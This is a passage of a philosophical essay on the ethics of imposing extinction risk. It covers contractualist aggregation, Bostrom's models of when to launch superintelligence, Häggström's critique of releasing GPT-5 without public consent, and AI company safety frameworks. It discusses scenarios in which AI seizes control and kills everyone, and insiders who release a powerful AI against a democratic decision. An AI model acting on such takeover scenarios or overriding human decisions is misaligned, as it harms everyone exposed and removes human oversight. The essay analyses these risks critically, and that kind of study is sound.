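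The case of Gareth, the trapped miner, raised the same problem, and another commenter gave a starker version in which only one of two missiles can be stopped. Under the ex ante method, we should stop the missile that will kill a man alone in a field, even though the other will certainly kill 1,000 unidentified people in large cities.

Bob Fischer, who co-wrote the essay, called this problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". He thinks every moral theory has some horrible implications, so he consults several and looks for actions that most of them support. That is a reasonable way to use the ex ante method, but it gives Arthur little reason to rely on the method alone.

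The essay also concedes that reducing the risk of extinction could take priority over saving lives now if the danger to living people were high enough and donors could reduce it enough. Suppose a donation reduced everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. It would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and each person's claim would be a thirtieth as strong as that of someone whose net reduced their risk by 0.3%. In Arthur's case, the stronger claims were about 2 million times as strong as the weaker ones. A ratio of 30 is small enough that someone who accepts limited aggregation might add up the claims.

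### Starting from Taurek's view

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, reaches a conclusion close to Curran's by a different argument. Like Taurek, she assumes that an outcome can be worse only for particular people, and that it is right to help whoever has the strongest claim. These assumptions seem at first to favour the distant future, because most people who will ever live have not been born yet, so the worst-off person in history probably hasn't been either.

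Moreno then considers how likely the help is to work. Like Curran, she separates independent risks, such as those from a disease, from shared ones, such as the risk to passengers on a ship that may sink. She thinks trying to prevent extinction is like trying to help the ship, because it will probably save nobody. She concludes that people who refuse to count numbers should mostly favour the near or medium term, though they could still support work on an extinction risk if it had a good enough chance of success.

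### People who will never exist

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, but it is hard to say whom that would wrong, because humanity will have descendants to complain only if it survives, and then they will have no complaint about extinction. Curran sets this problem aside by granting future people the same kinds of claims as the living, but argues that their claims are still weak.

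Rethink Priorities also grants that possible people have claims, but discounts those claims heavily because any particular person is very unlikely to be born. Even a given couple could conceive any of a vast number of different children, since a man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives possible people no weight at all. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020), she considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

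- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people to suffer or die.
- It would cause psychological trauma.

She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, which concern harm to existing people. A contractualist who let possible people complain about not being born would have trouble avoiding the conclusion that people wrong somebody whenever they are not having children. Even the largest families leave almost every possible person uncreated.

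This has some strange consequences. According to *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024), Finneron-Burns finds no obvious moral objection to extinction if everyone freely chooses not to have children. Moreno recalls Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would destroy humanity's whole future. Counting only deaths among today's 8 billion people reverses that judgement, because the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills just 80 million more.

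Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes other explanations of why extinction would be bad. Some philosophers appeal to the number of flourishing lives it would prevent, while others think humanity itself is valuable and should be conserved. Neither reason is a complaint that an individual could make on their own behalf. Contractualists can still accept such reasons, since Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to each other, but those reasons would then belong to a part of morality that contractualism doesn't explain.

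### Creating a risk

Contractualists can still object to someone who creates a risk of extinction, because that person endangers everyone now alive. Each of those people has a complaint, whether or not future people do.

If Arthur treats the patients, he leaves the inhabitants in a danger that already existed, but he doesn't endanger anyone himself. The inhabitants' claims to his help compete with the patients' claims. But suppose he could treat the patients only by running a machine that added 1 in 2 million to the chance that all 100 million inhabitants would die. Under the expected-value rule, there is no important difference between the cases, because in both, treating the patients saves ten lives and means 50 more expected deaths among the inhabitants. But now Arthur would be putting the inhabitants at risk himself, and he could avoid this by leaving the machine off. He would owe each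 of them a justification, and one person's unanswered complaint would be enough to make the act wrong.

That complaint could still be too weak to outweigh the patients' claims. Each inhabitant would lose ten and a half minutes of life in expectation. If killing someone is as bad as failing to save 100 people, as in Lazar's example of the sniper, the complaint is as strong as a claim to be saved from losing about seventeen and a half hours of life. The patients stand to lose decades, so on this comparison Arthur may run the machine. He could not run it if it would only extend some people's lives by an hour each.

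A larger risk, such as a 1% chance of killing everyone, would shorten the life expectancy of each person with 40 years left by about 146 days. If endangering people counts for 100 times as much as failing to help them, the complaint of someone with nothing to gain from the risk is as strong as the claim of a patient who will certainly die without help. This result doesn't depend on adding together different people's claims. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but some factor of this kind makes creating a catastrophic risk much harder to justify than failing to reduce one.

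One objection is that such a factor would forbid nearly everything. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that even everyday acts slightly alter the timing of conceptions, and therefore which people will exist. Those people will suffer harms as well as enjoy benefits. If the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons to benefit people or prevent harm, it seems that everyone should do as little as possible. D'Alessandro endorses Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act does not raise anyone's risk beforehand. On this view, a trip to the shops need not be objectionable merely because it changes who will be born, but Arthur's machine is objectionable because it makes particular people less safe.

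Parfit's example of broken glass is harder to classify. A camper leaves broken bottles in the woods, and years later a child steps on one. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' essay asked whether contractualists must say that burying the glass was pointless, since any particular child was so unlikely to find it. Fischer replied that leaving it would be callous, and that only someone else's weighty interests could excuse it. The camper surely has a stronger duty to bury the glass than a passing walker does, because the camper created the danger.

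Reducing a risk can therefore be more than charity. Aaron James applies a similar thought to systemic risks, which arise from many people's combined activities even though none is wrong on its own. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) describes his view that fairness requires reasonably available precautions that give each person at risk a favourable ratio of expected benefits to expected costs. If Arthur had made his fortune from the AI systems that endanger the country, funding security research would be more like burying his own broken glass, and he could not simply weigh it against other good causes.

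### One person or 8 billion

James's condition concerns each person's own benefits and risks, so it does not directly depend on how many people might die together. Any duty based only on individual complaints, taken one at a time, has this awkward feature. Suppose one machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a single bystander, and another has the same chance of killing everyone on Earth. The strongest individual complaint is the same against both machines, but it is hard to believe that using them would be equally wrong.

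This can matter even if both acts are forbidden. People sometimes have to choose between two dangerous acts, and a benefit that justifies endangering one person might not justify endangering everyone.

D'Alessandro considers an AI system that followed a theory like Taurek's, on which the number of people affected does not matter. Some philosophers who reject aggregation would hold a lottery weighted by the size of each group. D'Alessandro calculates that in a choice between extinction and losing half the population, this lottery would leave a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With a fair coin, the chance would be 1 in 2. He concludes that such theories are "indifferent to safety at best".

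His example is weaker than it looks because the half who would die in the lesser disaster would also die in the greater one. Choosing extinction would therefore be worse for the other half and better for nobody. Moreno points out that even a follower of Taurek should save additional people when nobody else would die as a result, so no lottery is needed. But her point doesn't apply when the two groups are separate, as when someone must endanger either one person or everyone else.

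Moreno also suggests that people could agree in advance to save the larger group, since each would be more likely to belong to it. She admits this doesn't extend to future generations, because people alive today already know which group they are in.

Limited aggregation does better than a strict one-by-one comparison of claims. If one person faces a risk of 1.1 in 1,000 and everyone else faces 1 in 1,000, the strict comparison protects the one person, but limited aggregation allows the other people's claims to be added up. D'Alessandro accepts that views allowing limited aggregation need not be indifferent between one death and extinction.

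They still fail when the individual risks are very different. Suppose someone must either expose one person to a 50% chance of dying or expose the other 8 billion people to a 1 in 10,000 chance that they all die. The first option has 0.5 expected deaths and the second has 800,000. If Harry would be morally required to run a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying to save a child who had a 50% chance of choking to death, then Curran's test implies that the 8 billion claims are irrelevant and that the right choice is to impose the risk on the 8 billion.

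A defender of the duty could say that individual complaints determine whether an act is wrong, while the number of people wronged determines how wrong it is. Endangering everyone would then be worse than endangering one person, because it would wrong 8 billion people. But if the number of people wronged can make an act worse, it is hard to see why it can't also affect how large a benefit would be needed to justify the act.

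Curran still believes that nobody may let a train run over a man on the track to spare its passengers a delay, however many passengers there are. But she also believes that people may spend money on preventing catastrophes even if it would otherwise go towards saving patients. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently allow for both beliefs.

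## Launching superintelligence to lengthen lives

Arthur had to choose whether to help dying patients or people whom AI might kill. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers a choice in which the dying and those at risk from AI are the same people. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure ageing and nearly every disease, but launching it might also kill everyone. Almost everyone now alive will die within a century anyway unless medicine improves enormously.

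Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it works, the patient gets many more years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people die every day.

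The comparison does identify a real difference, since the people endangered by a launch could gain a great deal from it, whereas the sleeping stranger had nothing to gain from the game of roulette.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone and L is the number of years a person has left without it, launching raises that person's life expectancy when

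$$(1-p)\times 1400 > L, \quad\text{or}\quad p<1-\frac{L}{1400}$$

The average person has about 40 years left, so the limit is 97%. It is 96% for someone with 60 years left and 99% for someone with 9. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

These figures count a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3% a year, because people may care less about what happens to them later. The 1,400 years are then worth only 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years are worth 18. He then supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good. Finally, he allows for diminishing returns, since ten extra years may matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. His formulas give these limits:

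| Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone | 9 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 78% | 44% | 34% |
| Discounted, and later life is twice as good | 89% | 72% | 67% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 81% | 61% | 56% |

Discounting alone more than halves the limit for the average person. But even the lowest figure in the table would permit a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

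### Waiting for safety research

People could also launch later, after more research has made the technology safer. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at p₀ and falls continuously at rate r. In Bostrom's model, people have a constant yearly chance of dying, m₀, before the launch and a much lower one, m₁, after it. If they launch after t years, their life expectancy is

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

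The first term is the life they can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If people have 40 years left, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best time to launch is in 9.4 years. At first, a year of research lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. By the time the risk is 19%, another year would lower it by less than 2 points, so people do better by launching.

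Launching early is best when progress in reducing the risk is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the research is soon finished. The longest delays are best when progress is at a rate between these. The tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the results can change sharply with the assumptions. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes only 1% of it each year. If all years count equally, people should launch at once. With 3% discounting, they should wait 29 years. If later life is also twice as good, they should again launch at once, and with diminishing returns they should wait 4.4 years. Bostrom says such adjustments do not overturn his basic result, but that seems too confident when progress is this slow.

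The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because it gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, when most people will live for decades before their risk becomes high. A 2.5% yearly death rate among 8 billion people means 200 million deaths a year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. With today's death rate, the risk at which to launch falls from 19% to about 6%. The death rate will rise as the people now alive grow older, so the true launch risk is a little higher, but the best delay is probably 15 to 20 years instead of 9.4.

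### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the years before anyone can build a sufficiently capable system from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work. In several of his scenarios, research removes risk at 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best plan is then often the one he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

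In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research removes 5% of it a year until the system exists. If nobody can speed up development, people should pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, by which time the risk is about 20%. If they can speed it up, they should build the system immediately and pause for the same 1.3 years. The risk at launch is then about 26%, because they miss the five years of earlier research. In the model, the benefit of launching five years sooner outweighs the increase of 6 percentage points in the chance of killing everyone.

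Bostrom also adds safety tests, so that people launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In his scenarios, the tests improve the expected outcome by less than 4%, partly because he assumes they are infrequent and not very sensitive. He says tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

He worries that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. It could drive development underground or into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He therefore says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

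### An earlier model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024) had already studied a similar trade-off in *The AI Dilemma*, which asks when people should accept a risk of extinction in exchange for faster economic growth. One result of his simple model, according to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of a talk he gave, is that people should use AI for 40 years, multiplying their consumption by 55, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. This result is very sensitive to how averse people are to risk. If they would be rich enough without AI, they may have too much to lose to accept any risk.

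In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones explains that the acceptable risk could rise from 4% to 25% or more if AI halved mortality. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom's model also depends on this tradeoff.

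Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to allow for economic growth without AI and for a pause to work on safety. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people have less to gain from AI if they would become richer anyway.

### What each person could object to

If the only alternative is never to launch, judging a launch by each person's prospects beforehand is very permissive. On Bostrom's simplest figures, even a baby with 80 years left would gain in expectation from a launch with a 94% chance of killing everyone. Everyone older would gain too, so the launch would satisfy ex ante Pareto. Whoever launched could justify it to each person in the same way that the health authorities could justify the risky vaccine to each child. Judging ex post is hardly stricter, because the catastrophe would strike everyone or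 no one.

It matters a great deal that the alternative is never. Suppose the risk is 50% now, research removes 10% of it a year, and people could launch either now or in ten years, when the risk would be 17%. Bostrom's formula gives these life expectancies:

| Years left without a launch | Launch now | Launch in 10 years | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 1 | −699 |
| 9 | 700 | 387 | −313 |
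| 40 | 700 | 909 | +209 |
| 60 | 700 | 988 | +288 |

Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict over when to launch superintelligence. He says that those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay.

Comparing complaints one by one favours launching now, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. Someone with a year to live loses 699 years if the launch is delayed. Nobody can lose that much from an immediate launch, since even a person certain to survive the next ten years would lose only about 466. The dying person therefore has the strongest complaint. The expected-value rule, applied to the same people, favours the delay because the average person gains 209 years from it. A duty owed to each person separately leads to the more reckless choice here, as it did when one child's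 legs outweighed a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction.

There are two ways to avoid this result. Someone who accepts limited aggregation could say that 466 years is close enough to 699 that the complaints can be added together, in which case the many people who gain from waiting would prevail. One could also treat endangering people as worse than failing to rescue them. An immediate launch would expose healthy people to a much greater risk of being killed, whereas a delay would leave dying people without a cure. If endangering people counts for even twice as much, healthy people have the stronger complaint.

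The alternatives also include other ways to lengthen lives. Commenters on the paper complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to defeat ageing without superintelligence, though he does consider what would follow if it did. In one scenario, with an initial risk of 80% and 3% discounting, the best pause increases from 6.3 years to 18 if mortality has already fallen to the post-launch level. With 1.5% discounting, it would be 34 years. His conclusion that people should hurry therefore depends on a forecast that other research will be slow. The surgery comparison makes this easy to overlook because it supposes that the patient has no other treatment.

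### Killing 97% of people

One commenter pointed to the paper's footnote 21, in which Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. On that reading, a launch could be certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the victims are chosen at random, everyone has the same prospects as in a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The simple model therefore scores the two equally, but most people would find the certain killing monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should find the gamble even worse, because the 3% who survive the certain killing could rebuild.

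Bostrom replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only the conditions under which launching raises life expectancy, and his later models take more into account. The commenter answered that the objection also applies to those models, with whatever risk remains at the launch time they recommend. The commenter seems right. In the scenario above, the corresponding launch would kill 26% of humanity for certain.

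Bostrom also pointed out that the lottery would leave people with radically unequal outcomes, which egalitarians oppose even if everyone had the same chance. That is a difference, but it hardly explains why the killing seems monstrous. Comparing complaints after the event doesn't explain it either, because the survivors have the larger complaints. Each victim loses 40 years, while each survivor would have lost 1,360 years if nobody had launched.

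His most important reply is that going out and killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good or bad. This distinction between endangering people and failing to help them may excuse a government that decides not to ban superintelligence. It is a much weaker excuse for a company that launches it, because the company would be doing more than allowing something to happen. The company could still say that it intends nobody's death, but the roulette player who hopes the chamber is empty could say the same.

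### What people want besides more years

In these calculations, Bostrom counts only people now alive, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. In earlier work he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. He estimated that there could be 10¹⁶ future people, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would protect 10¹⁴ future lives in expectation. By comparison, about 62 million people die during a year's delay. An expected-value rule that includes future people would therefore favour waiting far longer, as long as research kept reducing the risk.

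One commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told another commenter that he would not argue that the person-affecting perspective is correct. He was working out what follows from a view that might form part of a more complicated morality. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this kind of disclaimer evasive because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusion whenever someone challenges it, while policymakers may still act on it. Bostrom admitted, in reply to a similar complaint in the comments, that people might well quote the paper misleadingly.

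Häggström's other objection is that people care about more than how long and how well they live. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, but he offers no survey to support this. A commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad, so it is unclear how much weight the public gives to humanity's future. But people can refuse the gamble without caring about future generations. Some do not want to live for centuries, so a launch would risk their lives for little benefit to them.

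Others may think that dying at 30 is a tragedy but dying at 90 is not. Bostrom calls a version of this the "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little to how well a life has gone. He accepts that this view would favour a much longer delay, since an early launch could deprive young people of most of an ordinary life for the sake of years that matter less. He rejects the view because old age is usually a time of illness and loss, which a successful launch would prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but not that young people should risk theirs for an extra thousand years.

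### Operating without the patient's agreement

A surgeon normally may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would lengthen that person's life. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He also considers it paternalistic to override people's actual preferences on the grounds that they would live longer on average.

Bostrom told a commenter who made a related point that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the odds can inform it. He regards who ought to decide about AI as a separate question. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but it also means that the surgery comparison can't justify a launch unless the people at risk have agreed to it.

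Frick's argument for the risky vaccine has the same gap when the patients are adults. Clara is too young to choose for herself, but anyone who cared only about a particular adult would ask what that adult wanted.

Consent also affects how to weigh the possible deaths. When a patient has agreed to an operation, a surgeon can weigh the years at risk equally against the years to be gained. Without agreement, killing the patient looks much worse than failing to extend the patient's life. Suppose it counts for 100 times as much, as in Lazar's example of the sniper. For someone with 40 years left, the launch is then permissible only if

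$$100\times 40\,p<1360\,(1-p)$$

which lowers the limit from 97% to about 25%. The factor of 100 is again only an illustration, but anyone who accepts a finite factor must also accept that a large enough benefit would permit a substantial risk of killing everyone.

### Utilitarians at AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, warns that people inside AI companies might gamble with humanity for a different reason. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. If AI systems could be conscious and far happier than people, a total utilitarian might favour giving them most of the world's resources, or even letting them replace humanity. In the essay's scenario, voters decide to keep humans in control, but utilitarians release a powerful AI anyway because they think too much future happiness is at stake. The essay calls the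 influence of such people an insider threat and suggests that the government should eventually block it.

The theory has this implication if its assumptions about AI well-being are correct, but the evidence that anyone would act on it is much weaker. The essay cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. That is one person's estimate of an attitude, and the essay concedes that possibly none of the influential employees it discusses endorse extinction. Bostrom's argument for an early launch is also different, because it leaves out AI well-being and considers only how long people now alive can expect to survive.

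Defenders of faster development have replied that the usual case for delay is not really utilitarian. That case rests on the enormous future value that extinction would destroy. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would destroy that value, but an AI that killed everyone might go on to build its own civilisation, with vast numbers of conscious minds. On this argument, utilitarians who still favour delay are simply preferring their own species unless they can show that the AI civilisation would contain less well-being than a human one.

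Supporters of delay could reply that AI systems might not be conscious, or might pursue things of no value. Their accusers accept that this case can be made but say that supporters rarely make it. Since nobody knows what AI minds would be like, an impartial utilitarian has no obvious reason to assume they would be better or worse than humans.

A duty not to endanger people avoids this dispute. If an AI killed 8 billion people, each of them would have a complaint, even if whatever came afterwards were happy. Someone can therefore oppose a launch without valuing the human species for its own sake. But Bostrom's argument concerns the same 8 billion people, and anyone who appeals to what they are owed must also justify the delay to those who will die during it.

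## Releasing a frontier AI model without public consent

In a paper dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Häggström compares Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to a taxi driver approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks the three passengers whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Altman was deciding whether to release the model, which he hoped would be useful to many millions of people, but Häggström thought it might seize control from humans and kill everyone.

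Häggström thinks Altman's duty to hold back is stronger than the driver's, for three reasons. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model will cause disaster. The possible benefits and harms of releasing one are both vastly greater. And the driver asks the passengers first, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the 8 billion people he might be endangering.

He seems right about consent, but the higher stakes don't clearly count against Altman. A taxi passenger with 40 years left would lose an expected 146 days of life to save five minutes, which is a terrible trade on any theory, including the expected-value rule. A widely used AI model might do enough good to make some risk worthwhile overall. A duty not to endanger people would conflict with expected value only if the model did that much good, and the taxi case doesn't help settle that conflict.

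### How small a chance is small enough?

If GPT-5 had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't call the release wrong on that basis alone, because of problems like Pascal's mugging. He may be too cautious, because a one in a million risk is large enough to regulate. The British nuclear waste rules that Kent used were written for yearly risks of that size.

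The expected-value rule would permit the release if it saved more than 8,000 similar lives, perhaps by speeding up medical research. If endangering people counts 100 times as much as failing to help them, and the risks to different people can be added up, the release would have to save more than 800,000.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that humanity faces so many other extinction threats that the hope of AI preventing them is worth this risk.

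The 2% figure therefore rests on a personal judgement about accepting one danger to reduce others. If survival is all that matters, this is worthwhile only if AI would reduce the other risks of extinction by more than two percentage points, and nobody knows whether it would. Treating the limit as a matter of individual taste is also odd, because people may decide how much risk to take with their own lives, but AI development would expose everyone to the same risk, including those whose limit is far below 2%.

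Häggström doesn't give a number for his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at well over 10%. He also says developers should have to show that the risk is small before a release. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said there is a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". That could include disasters that most people survive, so his estimate isn't directly comparable with Aaronson's 2%. But a company whose chief executive believes this can't defend its work by calling the risk negligible, as the physicists did with their colliders.

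Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a much stricter limit of about 1 in 100 million a year. Like the failure rates regulators set for nuclear reactors, this is a standard for developers to meet, not an estimate of how dangerous AI is. It is based on a judgement about how safe a technology should be when a failure could kill everyone.

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Expected loss for someone with 40 years left | When extinction becomes more likely than not |
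|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Aaronson) | 160 million | 292 days | After 35 repetitions |
| 1 in a million (Häggström's example) | 8,000 | 21 minutes | After about 693,000 repetitions |
| 1 in 100 million a year (Russell) | 80 a year | 13 seconds a year | After about 69 million years |

Russell's limit is still far looser than Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year. But no developer could currently show that it meets even Russell's limit, because of the chance that its safety argument is flawed.

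### One release after another

Aaronson's 2% applies to AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each release. If a 2% risk were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from OpenAI's competitors. After a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases is

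$$0.98^{35}\approx 0.49$$

To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each could have at most about a 1 in 1,700 chance of killing everyone.

However, the risks may not be independent. The whole 2% could come from doubt about a single question, such as whether the usual training methods produce models that turn against people. In that case, the first release might be fatal if they do, and the other 34 might be harmless if they don't, so the total risk would stay close to 2%. But surviving one release is only weak evidence about a more capable model, which might succeed at something its predecessors could not attempt. The risks probably do accumulate, though perhaps more slowly than the formula implies.

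The benefits of repeated releases don't add up the way the risks do. When a better model replaces a good one, people who already had the good one gain only the improvement, so a company that credits each release with everything AI can do will count the same benefits many times. Someone would also have to divide any limit on total risk among releases, which competing companies are unlikely to do on their own.

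### Vetoes, votes and public buy-in

Häggström doubts that the medical rule of informed consent can be extended to large engineering projects. Applied to AI, the rule would seem to require Altman to get everyone's consent before releasing a frontier model, just as a surgeon needs the patient's. Häggström cites a 2006 article in which Hansson repeats his objection that individual vetoes would stop almost every large project. Hansson adds that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

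Häggström accepts this, but he thinks companies still need democratic consent from the population as a whole. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. Apart from the danger of extinction, he expects the companies' plans, if they succeed, to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he considers it unjust to do that to people without their agreement.

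A vote can't fully replace individual consent. A patient who agrees to an operation largely gives up the right to complain about having been put at risk, but a voter who loses a referendum keeps that right. If 80% of the world's population voted to release a dangerous model, the other 1.6 billion people would face the danger against their will.

There is still a good reason to vote, because everyone must live with the same decision. No one can exempt dissenters from a risk to the whole planet, and letting any one of them stop the release would impose that person's choice on everybody else. Democracies justify building an airport that some residents oppose in the same way. The justification is weaker when the people outvoted might die, especially if most of the benefits go to the majority. A vote therefore seems better as an additional safeguard than as a substitute for justifying the risk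 to each person.

It also matters who votes. Democrats who won back control of Congress in November 2026 have stressed the need to regulate AI, Swenson reports. But voters in that election did not vote on any particular release, and Americans make up only about 4% of the people a catastrophe would kill.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". Requiring both is sensible, since the public could reject a risk that scientists agreed was small, or accept one that they considered enormous. The word "strong" suggests that a bare majority would not be enough, but the statement doesn't specify how to measure support or whether people in every country would have to give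 it. The ban also would not apply to releasing a model that falls short of superintelligence, even if that model carried some risk of catastrophe.

People disagree about whether the public would accept the risks of advanced AI. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a majority of people, at least in the West, want to slow its development. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Both could be right, because people's willingness to accept a risk depends on its size and on what they get in return, and a new chatbot doesn't offer immortality. Even a correct prediction that the public would agree to a release doesn't mean the public has consented to it.

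### Can people who drive object?

Decker also thinks it is hypocritical to oppose advanced AI on the grounds that endangering people is wrong, because its opponents drive to work, although they might run somebody over, and talk to people, although they might give them flu. He concludes that raising other people's risk of death can't be wrong in itself, and that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has already conceded to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter.

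The first part of this argument, the problem of paralysis, defeats only a duty never to impose any risk, which hardly anyone accepts. Opponents of a release can still argue that the risk is much too large, or that the people bearing it get too little in return.

A single release can carry far more expected deaths than a single driver. The World Health Organization estimates that road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. With more than a billion drivers, that is roughly a thousandth of a death per driver per year. A release with a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people has 8,000 expected deaths, about 8 million times as many as one driver in a year.

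Decker could answer that the world's drivers together kill 8,000 people in less than three days, and that few opponents of AI want to ban cars. Both points are true, so the small risk from each driver can't be the whole justification for driving. Driving is also justified partly because governments, rather than drivers, limit the risk that drivers impose. Governments make drivers pass a test, buy insurance, obey speed limits and stay sober, and voters can replace those governments. A driver who decided that a 2% chance of killing someone was acceptable would soon lose their licence. The comparison with driving supports public control over AI releases at least as much as it supports the freedom to make them.

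Decker is also wrong that arguing about probabilities means accepting consequentialism. Comparing complaints one by one and Lazar's method of discounting duties both use probabilities, but neither implies that a large enough gain for some people always justifies endangering others. Whether it does is the real disagreement with consequentialists, and it remains even if both sides agree on every probability.

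His other argument is that extinction only changes the timing of deaths that would happen anyway, but the same could be said in defence of any murder. His better reply is that AI offers the people it endangers a chance of escaping death. However, this is essentially Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence, and it depends on the numbers that Decker says someone who believes in duties can't discuss.

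### What companies check before a release

The safety frameworks that AI companies publish do not require them to calculate the expected value of a release. They rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger precautions. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023. The company would test each model's abilities in four areas:

- cyberattacks
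- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion
- acting autonomously

It would rate the risk in each of four areas as low, medium, high or critical, and the highest rating would determine what it could do with the model.

This rating system is more like a duty than an expected-value calculation, because a model's usefulness doesn't affect its rating. But because the overall rating is just the highest rating in any area, dangers in different areas don't add up. A model that falls just short of the high level in all four areas gets the same overall rating as one that does so in only one area, even though the first could cause a disaster in more ways.

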